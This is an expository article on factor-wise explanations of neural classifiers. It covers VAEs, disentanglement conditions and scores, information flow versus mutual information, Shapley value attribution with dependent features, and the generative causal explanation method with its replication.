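# Disentangled latent factors and factor-wise explanations of neural classifiers

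## What is a factor-wise explanation of a classifier?

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes a probability for each of several classes. It uses a very large number of weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why a photograph was classified as it was. A factor-wise explanation instead describes the inputs using a handful of learned latent factors, each of which ideally governs one property, such as colour or size. It then gives a separate measure of each factor's influence on the classifier's output. The factors come from a second network, a generative model, which can produce new inputs from chosen factor values.

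In an example adapted from *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020), a classifier takes a picture of a single coloured shape and outputs the probability that the object is red. A generative model produces these pictures from two latent factors, z_1 for colour and z_2 for shape. If z_1 moves from one end of its range to the other while z_2 stays fixed, the object changes from blue to red and the classifier's output rises from near 0 to near 1. If z_2 moves while z_1 stays fixed, the circle becomes a square and the output does not change. The explanation is that this classifier responds to colour and not to shape. A series of pictures in which one factor varies and the others stay fixed is called a traversal.

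The explanation concerns the classifier, not the true label. Suppose the network had been trained to recognise circles on data in which most circles were red. If the traversals came out as above, they would show that it had learned the wrong property. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which explains image classifiers by changing one latent attribute at a time, lists finding such biases among the uses of its method. For a network that tells cats from dogs, its example explanation is that larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by 10%.

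Saliency maps, the more common kind of visual explanation, score each pixel by its bearing on the output and show the scores as a heatmap. For the colour classifier, such a map would highlight the object, but the same pixels carry both its colour and its shape, so the map would not show which one matters. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found this problem with a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. They made maps with four popular methods, but the maps could not separate stroke thickness and rotation from the loops that distinguish the digits, since all three occupy the same pixels. *Explaining in Style* points out that heatmaps show where an image would have to change to alter the output, but not how. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also criticizes these maps for not breaking the classifier's internal representation into features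 that a researcher can follow across images or classes.

Saliency maps have the advantage that many of them need only the classifier. A factor-wise explanation also needs a second model, whose quality limits the quality of the explanation. If z_1 changed the shape as well as the colour, "z_1 has a large influence" would still be true, but a reader who had labelled z_1 "colour" would wrongly attribute that influence to colour alone.

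### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), the generative model that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use for images. Much of the research on disentanglement also builds on the VAE. One pass through a VAE has three steps.

1. The encoder takes an image x and outputs two numbers for each latent factor, a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. Together they describe a Gaussian distribution q(z | x) over the codes that could stand for this image.
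2. The model samples a code from that distribution, z_i = μ_i + σ_i ε_i, where ε_i is standard Gaussian noise. Keeping the noise separate in this way lets training adjust μ_i and σ_i by ordinary gradient methods.
3. The decoder turns the code z back into an image, or strictly into a distribution p(x | z) over images.

To generate a new picture, the model samples a code from the prior p(z) and decodes it, without using the encoder. The designer fixes the prior in advance, usually as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

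The codes of real images need not follow the prior. Encoding every image in the dataset and pooling the results gives the aggregate posterior, which Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, approximate for a dataset of n images as

q(z) ≈ (1/n) Σ_j q(z | x_j).

Much of the confusion about disentanglement comes from conflating the prior, which the modeler chooses, with the aggregate posterior, which results from training and shows where the data lie in the space of codes.

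Training needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z)],

the average, over draws from q, of how much more probable q makes each draw than p does. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, and otherwise positive. The VAE's training objective, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, is then

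ELBO(x) = E_q(z|x)[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards reconstruction, meaning that codes sampled for x decode to something close to x. The second penalizes the encoder for any departure from the prior. The expression is called a lower bound because it can never exceed log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to the image. Training raises this bound because the probability itself takes too much computation.

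With Gaussian factors the KL term has a simple form, in which factor i contributes ½(μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − ln σ_i²). If the encoder outputs μ_i = 0 and σ_i = 1 for every image, the contribution is zero, but the factor carries no information about the images. An output of μ_i = 2 and σ_i = 0.1 specifies the code precisely and adds about 3.8 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Using a factor therefore lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the KL term. Mathieu and colleagues note that if the encodings of different images hardly overlap, the space of codes becomes a lookup table in which nearness means nothing, while if they overlap too much, a code carries little information about its image. Methods that try to produce disentangled factors mostly change the weight of the KL term or of some part of it.

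### Influence, observed and intervened

Given a set of factors, an explanation still has to put a number on each one's influence. A common starting point is mutual information,

I(z_i; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | z_i),

where Y is the predicted class, H(Y) is the uncertainty about it (its entropy) and H(Y | z_i) is the average uncertainty that remains once z_i is known. Suppose half the objects are red and half blue, shapes are evenly spread over both, and the classifier is always certain. Before anything is known about an object, the uncertainty about its predicted class is 1 bit. Sorting the objects by colour removes all of it, so colour scores 1 bit. Sorting them by shape removes none, because each pile is still half red, so shape scores 0.

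If the data change so that 90% of the red objects are circles and 90% of the blue ones are squares, the same classifier gives a different result. Now 90% of circles are red, so the uncertainty about the classifier's output that remains once shape is known falls to about 0.47 bits, and the mutual information between shape and output is about 0.53 bits, even though the classifier still ignores shape. The mutual information correctly measures how strongly shape and output are associated in the data, but it is wrong as an account of what the classifier responds to.

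An intervention repairs this. The notation do(z_2 = c) means setting the shape to c regardless of what normally determines it, so that colours keep the proportions they had before. Where neither factor causes the other,

p(y | do(z_2 = c)) = Σ p(z_1) p(y | z_1, z_2 = c),

with the sum running over the colours. Plain observation would put p(z_1 | z_2 = c) in place of p(z_1), which lets the colour of typical circles leak into the result. Under intervention, shape has no effect on the colour classifier in either dataset. A traversal is an intervention in this sense, carried out on the generative model. If colour and shape are statistically independent, p(z_1 | z_2 = c) equals p(z_1) and the two calculations agree.

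### Four conditions under one name

People who call a set of latent factors "disentangled" may mean any of several things. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) notes that the literature has no agreed definition of the word, nor of its near-synonym "factorized". For factor-wise explanations, four conditions matter:

- The prior factorises: p(z) = p(z_1) p(z_2) ⋯ p(z_d).
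- The aggregate posterior factorises: q(z) = q(z_1) q(z_2) ⋯ q(z_d).
- Each latent factor matches one generative factor, meaning one property that varied when the data arose.
- Each latent factor matches one human concept, meaning a property that people have a word for and can recognise.

The designer can choose a factorised prior, but that does not make the encoded data factorise. Suppose a dataset contains only red circles and blue squares, in equal numbers, and a code represents colour in z_1 and shape in z_2. All the encoded images lie in two opposite corners of the latent space, so z_1 predicts z_2. The prior spreads its draws evenly over all four corners, so half of them correspond to blue circles or red squares, which neither the encoder nor the decoder was trained on. An explanation built on such draws describes the classifier's behaviour on pictures that may not resemble any in the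 data.

Suppose next that the encoded data do factorise. The factors can still be the wrong ones. Let hue c and elongation s vary independently, each as a standard Gaussian, and let the learned code be

z_1 = (c + s)/√2 and z_2 = (c − s)/√2.

z_1 and z_2 are also independent standard Gaussians, so they would pass any test of independence. But raising z_1 makes the object both redder and longer. The colour classifier responds equally to z_1 and z_2, so a factor-wise explanation would correctly report two equally important factors, even though neither is colour. According to Mathieu and colleagues, much earlier work assumed that disentanglement meant capturing the true factors and not merely independent ones. Synthetic test data made the two easy to conflate, because the true factors in such data are independent by construction.

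A latent factor can also match a generative factor without matching a concept. A drawing program might colour each object by choosing amounts of red, green and blue light independently. A code with one latent factor per channel would then recover the generative factors perfectly. But turning up the green channel takes a red object through orange to yellow and a blue one to cyan, and no everyday word covers both changes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues aim to separate the factors that matter to the classifier from those that do not. They do not require the factors to match concepts, and they say that they do not in general expect them to be semantically meaningful.

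There may be no single correct list of generative factors to match. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) give the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and Ohm's law fixes the voltage from current and resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code that holds all four is correct, and so is one that holds only temperature and current, so the choice between them depends on what the code is for.

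Meeting one condition also does not guarantee meeting the ones above it. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) observes that hair length and gender are distinct concepts, although they are often statistically dependent. A code with one factor for each would satisfy the condition on concepts but, on ordinary photographs, fail the condition on the aggregate posterior. Forcing the distribution of the encoded data to factorise would damage these factors, which are the ones a person wants to see.

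### What a disentanglement score measures

A disentanglement score measures how well latent factors match generative factors. Computing it requires data with a record of how each item was generated. Synthetic images are convenient because the program that draws them can also store each object's colour, shape and position. The encoder produces a code for every image, and the score compares these codes with the recorded factors.

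In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) divide what disentanglement scores measure into three properties. A code is modular if each latent factor carries information about only one generative factor. It is compact if each generative factor is encoded in only one latent factor. It is explicit if the values of the generative factors can be recovered from the code. The DCI score (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) reports these three properties separately. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses a version in which boosted decision trees predict each generative factor from the whole code, and the score measures how concentrated each latent factor's importance is on a single generative factor.

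Even a simple code can have one of these properties without another. A code that stores an angle as its sine and cosine is modular but not compact, and it avoids a jump where the angle passes from 360 degrees back to 0. Carbonneau and colleagues found that this code gets 1.0, the maximum, on the score introduced with the β-VAE, a variant of the VAE, but 0.0 on the mutual information gap, which penalises spreading a factor over two places. Codes that mix factors by rotation, like the one above with hue and elongation, can also do well on the β-VAE score. In a comparison in *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), a rotated code gets 0.96 on that score and 0.17 on the mutual information gap.

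The choice of score can affect which model someone selects. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs in 36 configurations on each of two standard image datasets and ranked the models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some ran in opposite directions. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) attributes such disagreements to researchers having designed the scores to reflect different characteristics.

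Some results are plainly wrong, not just different. Joshi and colleagues tested scores on codes they built by hand, so the right answer was known. One score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each generative factor with its best-correlated latent factor. Pure noise scored 0.83 on it when there were half as many latent factors as samples, and a code that kept one factor and dropped all the others scored a perfect 1.0. A single high score is therefore weak evidence, especially without a random code's score for comparison.

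The larger obstacle for explanation is the need for a record of the generative factors. Carbonneau and colleagues review only scores that require one, since very few scores work without it. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) likewise finds that most scores work only on datasets with known factors. Such records exist for drawn shapes and rendered objects. Hospital scans, for which explaining the classifier would be most useful, usually lack a complete list of what varied, so a good score on drawn shapes applies to them only by analogy.

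## Why do factor-wise explanations assume independent factors?

If two latent factors tend to vary together, the data alone may not show which one a classifier responds to, and different ways of dividing credit between them give different answers. Independent factors largely avoid this problem and make influence easier to compute. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues base their whole method on this assumption, so their derivation shows what it contributes.

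The latent factors fall into two groups. Those in z_R should affect the classifier's output, and those in z_S should supply whatever else a realistic picture needs. For a classifier that detects red objects, z_R would hold colour and z_S shape.

### The causal graph and information flow

The method starts from a graph of what causes what:

(z_R, z_S) → X → Y.

The decoder turns both groups of factors, z_R and z_S, into an image X, and the classifier turns X into a predicted class Y. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose the graph to meet three requirements: its arrows should represent causes and not just correlations, Y should be the classifier's output and not the true label, and X should cause Y, because the classifier computes Y from X. In this graph, z_R and z_S are independent because no arrow joins them and they have no common cause. The prior enforces this by drawing each factor separately.

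Both z_R and z_S lead to X, so the graph does not show how they differ. The difference comes from training, which is meant to arrange the decoder so that only z_R controls the features of X that the classifier uses.

The method also needs a measure of influence. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues wanted one that captures every kind of dependence, however nonlinear, and that works for indirect causes, since z_R reaches Y only through X. The average causal effect, which compares the mean output under two settings of a factor, fails the first requirement because it misses any change that leaves the mean alone. They chose information flow, which Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had introduced because two parts of a system can share information without any passing between them, if both received it from a common source. Information flow takes the formula for mutual information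 and puts interventional distributions in place of observed ones:

I(z_R → Y) = Σ_r p(r) Σ_y p(y | do(r)) log [ p(y | do(r)) / Σ_r′ p(r′) p(y | do(r′)) ].

r and r′ are values of z_R, and the sums over them become integrals for continuous factors. The numerator is the probability of class y when z_R is set to r, and the denominator is the average of that probability over all settings. If changing z_R never changes the class probabilities, the ratio is always 1, so its logarithm and the flow are both 0.

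The weights p(r) make the result depend on how often each value occurs. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes mutual information, which measures a cause's influence at its usual frequencies, from channel capacity, which measures the most influence it could have. Suppose a classifier's output copies a two-valued factor that takes the same value 99% of the time. The factor fully determines the output, but their mutual information is only 0.08 bits, while the channel capacity is 1 bit. An influence score therefore depends on both the classifier and the distribution of factors, which in this method is the prior.

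### Why information flow equals mutual information

Let p(y | r, s) be the probability that the classifier assigns class y to an image decoded from r and s. As with colour and shape earlier, setting z_R and observing it differ only in how they weight the values of the other factors:

p(y | do(r)) = Σ_s p(s) p(y | r, s), whereas p(y | r) = Σ_s p(s | r) p(y | r, s).

If z_R and z_S are independent, the two agree, so r can replace do(r) throughout the information flow. The denominator then becomes Σ_r′ p(r′) p(y | r′), which is just p(y), and the whole expression becomes

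Σ_r Σ_y p(r, y) log [ p(y | r) / p(y) ] = I(z_R; Y).

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues get the same result from a rule of the do-calculus, a set of rules for reasoning about interventions. The rule allows setting z_R to r to be replaced with observing that z_R equals r if z_R and Y would be independent once the arrows leaving z_R were deleted from the graph. In their graph, deleting those arrows leaves z_R connected to nothing, so the rule applies. If a hidden common cause drove both groups of factors, a route would remain from z_R back to that cause, forward to z_S and on to Y. The replacement would be invalid because observing z_R would also give information about z_S.

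Part of the result holds even when a hidden cause makes the factors dependent. If the hidden cause can affect the output only through the factors, then p(y | do(r), do(s)) equals p(y | r, s), because the hidden cause has no further effect once the factors are fixed. The mutual information between the output and all the factors together therefore still measures their total causal influence. But dividing that total among the individual factors, as a factor-wise explanation does, requires them to be independent.

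### Two coins that usually agree

Suppose z_1 and z_2 are fair coins that agree 90% of the time because of a hidden common cause, and the classifier's output copies z_1. The proportions are the same as in the dataset where most red objects were circles, so z_2 again has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the output. But the information flow from z_2 to the output is zero. Setting z_2 to either heads or tails leaves z_1 a fair coin, so the output is heads with probability 0.5 in both cases and every ratio in the formula is 1.

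Conditioning on the other factor in the observed data gives z_2 the right score, since z_2 adds nothing once z_1 is known. But it lowers the score of z_1 from 1 bit to 0.47, because z_2 already provides most of the information that z_1 would add. Ay and Polani describe the extreme case, in which the two coins always agree. The conditional mutual information between z_1 and the output is then 0, even though the output is a copy of z_1. If an intervention fixes z_2 instead, z_1 can still vary, and its information flow is the full 1 bit.

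### Shapley values and dependent features

The same difficulty has produced a long dispute about Shapley values, a common way to divide credit for a single prediction. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. In an explanation the players are features, and the payoff is the difference between the output for one input and the average output. Let v(T) be the expected output when only the features in the set T are known. The Shapley value of feature i is the average amount by which v rises when i joins the others, over every order in which n features could join:

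φ_i = Σ_T [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / [n · C(n − 1, |T|)].

The sum runs over all sets T that leave out i, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets with the same size as T.

The formula does not specify how to handle the features outside T. The conditional version averages over their distribution given the known values of the features in T. The marginal version averages over their joint distribution regardless of the values in T.

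Suppose z_1 and z_2 are standard Gaussians with correlation 0.8, the output is z_1, and both factors equal 1 for the input being explained. The average output is 0. If only z_2 is known, the conditional version predicts 0.8 for z_1, while the marginal version still predicts 0.

| Known factors | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| z_1 | 1 | 1 |
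| z_2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With two factors, the Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over two orders. In the conditional version, z_1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.6. z_2 adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4. In the marginal version, z_1 gets 1 and z_2 gets 0. As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional values approach an even split, even though the output does not depend on z_2.

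Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object to the conditional version for this reason. The designers of SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, had proposed the conditional version and approximated it with the marginal one by assuming independent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the marginal version is itself the right quantity. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the program. The true features may depend on one another, but anyone can change one of the numbers and leave the rest alone. The numbers cause the output, and no other causal knowledge is needed to work out the effect of changing them.

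*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion using two binary features with a common source and a model that returns only the first. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) makes the same point about linear models, where a feature with a coefficient of zero always gets a marginal value of zero but is guaranteed a conditional value of zero only if it is independent of the other features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes furthest and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features.

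The argument for conditional Shapley values is that marginal ones test the model on impossible combinations of features when the features are dependent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes this problem and mainly uses conditional values. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends marginal values for a loan applicant who wants to know which features directly raise the chance of approval, but observes that they evaluate the model outside the distribution of its data. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), both versions have serious problems, and the conditional one needs a further model of how the features are related. It also reports a disagreement over whether a feature that the model ignores should ever get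 credit for information it carries about other features.

The marginal version is better for explaining what a classifier responds to. Someone who reads in a conditional explanation that z_2 contributed 0.4 will expect changing z_2 to change the output, and it will not. However, the objection about impossible inputs still applies to the marginal version, and it applies to traversals too.

The two versions give the same numbers when the features are mutually independent and, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), only then. The designer of an explanation can't change the correlation between income and education, but has some control over latent factors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues contrast methods that assume the features in the data are independent with their own, which tries to learn independent factors.

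### Independent factors can still interact

Now let z_1 and z_2 be independent fair coins, and let the output be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing either factor alone leaves the output at even odds, so each factor has 0 bits of mutual information with the output. The two together determine the output, so they jointly have 1 bit.

Intervention gives the same result. With z_1 set to heads and z_2 left to vary, the output is still 1 half the time, so the information flow from z_1 is 0. A traversal, however, shows a large effect, because flipping z_1 always flips the output when z_2 stays fixed. The direction of the flip depends on z_2, so traversals that start from different images appear to contradict each other. To measure this effect, an intervention must also fix z_2, which Ay and Polani call imposing it. The table gives the scores, in bits,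 for the coin examples.

| Example | Factor | Mutual information | The same, given the other factor | Information flow | The same, with the other factor imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins agree 90% of the time, output copies z_1 | z_1 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| | z_2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coins always agree, output copies z_1 | z_1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | z_2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent coins, output is XOR | z_1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
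| | z_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues use XOR to argue against the average causal effect. They require that if an arrow in a causal graph has zero strength, deleting it should leave a graph that is still consistent with the data. In the XOR example, deleting either arrow leaves a graph that is inconsistent with the data. They also reject Ay and Polani's information flow because it does not meet all their requirements. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues preferred information flow because it measures the influence of one variable on another through all the variables in between.

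Shapley values do not show the interaction either. When the coins differ, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so each factor gets 0.25. These values correctly sum to the difference of 0.5, but two factors that each contributed 0.25 on their own would get the same values.

Scoring a group of factors jointly avoids the problem within the group. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues maximise I(z_R; Y) for the whole of z_R, and this would be 1 bit if z_R held both coins. A chart with one bar per factor would still show zero for each coin.

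### Three separate jobs for independence

If the factors are independent, the classifier's output has the same distribution whether we observe a factor's value or set it. The proof relies on this equivalence, but it is the easiest of the reasons for assuming independence to do without. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the usual difficulty with a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs, so isolating the sprinkler's effect on the pavement requires assumptions about how the garden works. A decoder requires no such assumptions, because its designer knows what goes into it. Anyone can set z_2 to a chosen value, draw the other factors from their own joint distribution, decode the result and pass it to the classifier, so the intervention is well defined whether or not the factors are independent. O'Shaughnessy and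 colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss dropping independence in future work. The formula for information flow would become more complex, but their sampling procedure would still work. They expect it to be harder to learn factors with causal links between them.

Independence also prevents double counting. In the example of the coins that agree 90% of the time, the separate mutual informations are 1 and 0.53 bits, a total of 1.53, although the output carries only 1 bit. The general relation for two factors is

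I(z_1, z_2; Y) = I(z_1; Y) + I(z_2; Y) − I(z_1; z_2) + I(z_1; z_2 | Y).

The term with the minus sign is the information the factors share, which the separate scores count twice. Independence makes it zero, so the separate scores can no longer add up to more than the joint one. The last term can still be nonzero, and in the XOR example it is the entire bit. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this term with an auction of paintings. Suppose beauty and historical value are independent, and either can lead to a sale. If a painting sold and has no historical value, it is probably beautiful, so knowing the outcome makes the two qualities dependent. Shapley values always add up to the total, so they cannot double count, but the conditional version can still credit one factor with another's effect.

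Finally, independence makes recombined factors plausible as data. In the dataset of red circles and blue squares, where colour and shape depend on each other, swapping colours between objects gives combinations that never occur. If two standard Gaussian factors have correlation 0.8, a code that sets one to 2 and the other to −2 has a probability density about five million times lower than it would have if the factors were independent. Even with the coins that agree 90% of the time, interventions on z_2 produce disagreeing pairs half the time, compared with 10% in the data.

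Implausible combinations can change the measured influence. Ay and Polani give an example in which two coins, z_1 and z_2, always agree and the output equals their common value. They compare two mechanisms that no observation could tell apart, because the coins never differ. If the coins did differ, the output would copy z_1 under the first mechanism and be random under the second. With z_2 imposed, the information flow from z_1 is 1 bit for the first mechanism and about 0.31 bits for the second. For a classifier, the corresponding score would depend on how the decoder draws objects that do not exist and how the classifier labels them.

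A factorised prior is enough for the first two purposes, provided the influence scores use samples from that prior. It is not enough for plausibility, which depends on the aggregate posterior. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say that priors that encourage independence more strongly would make their causal graph more valid. Even independent factors may not be the ones that generated the data, because Gaussian factors can stay independent when rotated.

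### How the method learns its factors

Training looks for a decoder g that maximises

I(z_R; Y) + λ · D(p(g(z_R, z_S)), p(X)).

The first term is the causal influence of z_R on the output. The second, D, is larger the more closely the generated images resemble the data. When g is the decoder of a VAE, D is the ELBO. The weight λ sets how much D counts relative to the influence term. Without D, the decoder could produce whatever images change the classifier's output most, including ones unlike anything in the dataset. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare this to telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. If λ is too large, D outweighs the influence term and z_R and z_S are less well separated.

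The influence term has no simple formula for neural networks, so each training step estimates it by sampling. In the experiments on the digits 3 and 8, the procedure was:

1. Draw 100 values of z_R from the prior.
2. For each of them, draw 25 values of z_S from the prior, decode the 25 resulting codes and run the classifier on the images.
3. Average the class probabilities over each set of 25 to estimate p(y | r), and over all 2,500 images to estimate p(y).
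4. Combine these averages into an estimate of I(z_R; Y).

Because the procedure samples z_S from its own distribution regardless of z_R, it directly simulates an intervention. It needs no labels for colour, thickness or any other property, but it does need the classifier's class probabilities and their gradients, which show how to change the decoder to increase the influence of z_R.

The user still has to choose λ and the number of factors in each group, K for z_R and L for z_S. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues propose a search that first trains with no factors in z_R and increases L until D stops improving, which gives the total number of factors needed. It then moves one factor at a time from z_S to z_R. After each move it raises λ until D is close to its earlier value, so that the factors do not gain influence by making the images unrealistic. The search stops when adding another factor to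 z_R no longer increases the influence, and it keeps the settings from before that last move.

### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove what the best factors are. The data are N-dimensional Gaussians with no preferred direction. The classifier gives class 1 the probability σ(aᵀx), where σ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and the vector a points in the direction in which the classifier's output changes. There is one factor in z_R and there are N − 1 in z_S. The decoder is linear too:

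x = w_R z_R + W_S z_S + noise.

The vector w_R is the direction in which the input moves when z_R changes, and the columns of W_S are the directions for the factors in z_S. Each of these vectors has length √(1 − γ), where γ < 1 is the variance of the noise.

Their Proposition 3 states that, for any positive λ, the objective is largest when w_R points along a and the columns of W_S are perpendicular to a and to one another. The factor in z_R then moves the input straight across the classifier's boundary, while the other factors move it only parallel to the boundary.

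The proof uses the identity I(z_R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | z_R). By symmetry, half the generated inputs fall on each side of the boundary whatever the directions are, so H(Y) is always log 2. That leaves H(Y | z_R) to minimise. Given z_R = t, the probability of class 1 is σ(s), with

s = t (aᵀw_R) / √(1 + aᵀW_S W_Sᵀa + γ‖a‖²).

The further s is from zero, the more certain the class. The numerator of s is largest in magnitude when w_R lies along a, and the denominator is smallest when W_S has no component along a. The data term D also favours directions at right angles, so the two terms of the objective do not conflict.

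The effect can be large. Take two dimensions, a = (3, 0) and γ = 0.1. If w_R lies along a, then z_R = 1 gives class 1 a probability of about 0.98. Turning both directions by 45 degrees lowers this probability to about 0.80, because changing z_S now also moves inputs across the boundary. The turned factors are still independent and fit the data equally well, so only the influence term rules them out. No such term applies within z_S, so any set of perpendicular directions at right angles to a works equally well there.

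The two terms can conflict for other classifiers. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also study one that gives class 1 a high probability only if the input is on the positive side of two perpendicular boundaries. With two factors in z_R and none in z_S, the influence term draws both factors towards the same diagonal direction, since moving along it changes the output most. Only the data term pushes them apart. With a small λ, the two factors do nearly the same thing, even though the prior draws them independently.

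### Experiments on digits and clothes

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested the method on small convolutional networks, a common kind of image classifier. The first distinguished 3s from 8s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 99.6% accuracy. The search gave one factor for z_R, seven for z_S, and λ = 0.05. Training took 8,000 steps with batches of 64 images. In the traversals, varying the single factor in z_R turned 3s into 8s and back, and the classifier's output changed with them. Varying the seven factors in z_S changed thickness, slant and other aspects of style without changing the output.

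A classifier of the digits 1, 4 and 9 needed two factors in z_R, and had two in z_S with λ = 0.1. In one traversal, the left branch of a 4 gradually closed into the loop of a 9 while the stem stayed in place. These results show clearly what the factors do to the displayed images, but they come from inspecting examples.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran the test on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, with a classifier that separated T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2% accuracy. The explanation used two factors in z_R, four in z_S, and λ = 0.05. The information flow to the output was large for the factors in z_R and small for those in z_S. They then replaced one factor at a time in the codes of validation images with a random draw from the prior. The classifier's accuracy dropped considerably if the factor belonged to z_R and hardly changed if it belonged to z_S.

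The gap in information flow is partly a check that training worked, since the objective rewards influence from z_R. The replacement test is stronger because it starts from real images. Neither test shows whether a latent factor matches a generative factor or a concept.

They also derive a limit on how much of the classifier's behaviour z_R can leave unexplained. With three classes, z_R's influence cannot exceed log 3, about 1.10 nats, and it reached 1.03. Someone who knew only z_R could therefore predict the classifier's output with an error of at most 5%. Since the factors are independent in the prior, z_S can have an influence of at most 0.07 nats, even counting all its interactions with z_R. But both limits are averages over codes drawn from the prior, so they apply to generated clothes and could hold even if the decoder's images looked little like the data. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues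 cut the decoder from 64 filters per layer to 8, the factors still roughly separated what mattered to the classifier from what did not, but the images corresponded only weakly to the training data.

### The replication

Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, rebuilt the method as a course project at the University of Amsterdam. The published code did not run when they began, so they wrote most of the code themselves from the paper's description. With the original settings, they reproduced the results for both sets of digits and the clothes. They also extended the replacement test to the digits, where it again separated z_R from z_S.

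They had more trouble with the search for K, L and λ, because the paper did not define when a value "plateaus" or "approaches" another. Using their own definitions, they selected one factor for z_R, nine for z_S, and λ = 0.001, a fiftieth of the original value, for the classifier of 3s and 8s. They found no significant difference in the resulting explanations, so the method does not seem to require precise settings, at least on this task.

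Verhoeven and colleagues report that the method consistently took more than five times as long to train as a plain VAE with the same architecture, although the training times they list give ratios between 4.7 and 6.4. For the 3s and 8s, training took 34 minutes instead of 5. They attribute the extra time to the influence term, which requires running 2,500 extra images through the decoder and the classifier at every step.

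Verhoeven and colleagues also tried the method on text, using a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 84% accuracy. The plain VAE alone took more than five hours to train. Text decoders often learn to ignore the latent code, and preventing this required a slow training schedule that could not also include the influence term. They therefore trained the VAE first and added the influence term afterwards. The method never separated the factors that mattered to the classifier from those that did not, and the influence term did not improve for more than three epochs, or passes through the data, in any run.

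This failure is hard to interpret because the text model differed from the image models in architecture and training schedule. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that known problems with text VAEs may have caused it, but they still doubt that the method, as implemented, would work beyond small datasets and simple classifiers.

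## How do disentanglement penalties push factors towards independence?

A factorised prior makes the factors independent in codes sampled from it, but they may still be dependent in the codes that an encoder gives to real images. Disentanglement penalties are extra terms in a VAE's training objective that push the factors in these encoded codes towards independence. The four best-known methods, β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE, date from 2017 and 2018, and later work builds on them.

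### Why a factorised prior is not enough

An ideal VAE would need no penalty. If the decoder reproduced the distribution of the data exactly and the encoder inferred codes perfectly, the aggregate posterior would equal the prior, and a factorised prior would give factorised codes. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, work out how far this holds in practice. For each image x, the prior and the decoder together imply a correct distribution over codes, p(z | x), which the encoder's q(z | x) only approximates. Averaging p(z | x) over the data gives a distribution that they call the expected posterior, written p*(z) here. Then

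KL(q(z) ‖ p*(z)) ≤ E_x[KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))].

Training the encoder lowers the right-hand side, which pulls q(z) towards p*(z). But training rarely brings it to zero, and p*(z) can differ from the prior if the model does not fit the data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these two gaps explain why plain VAEs show some disentanglement on handwritten digits but not on more complex images.

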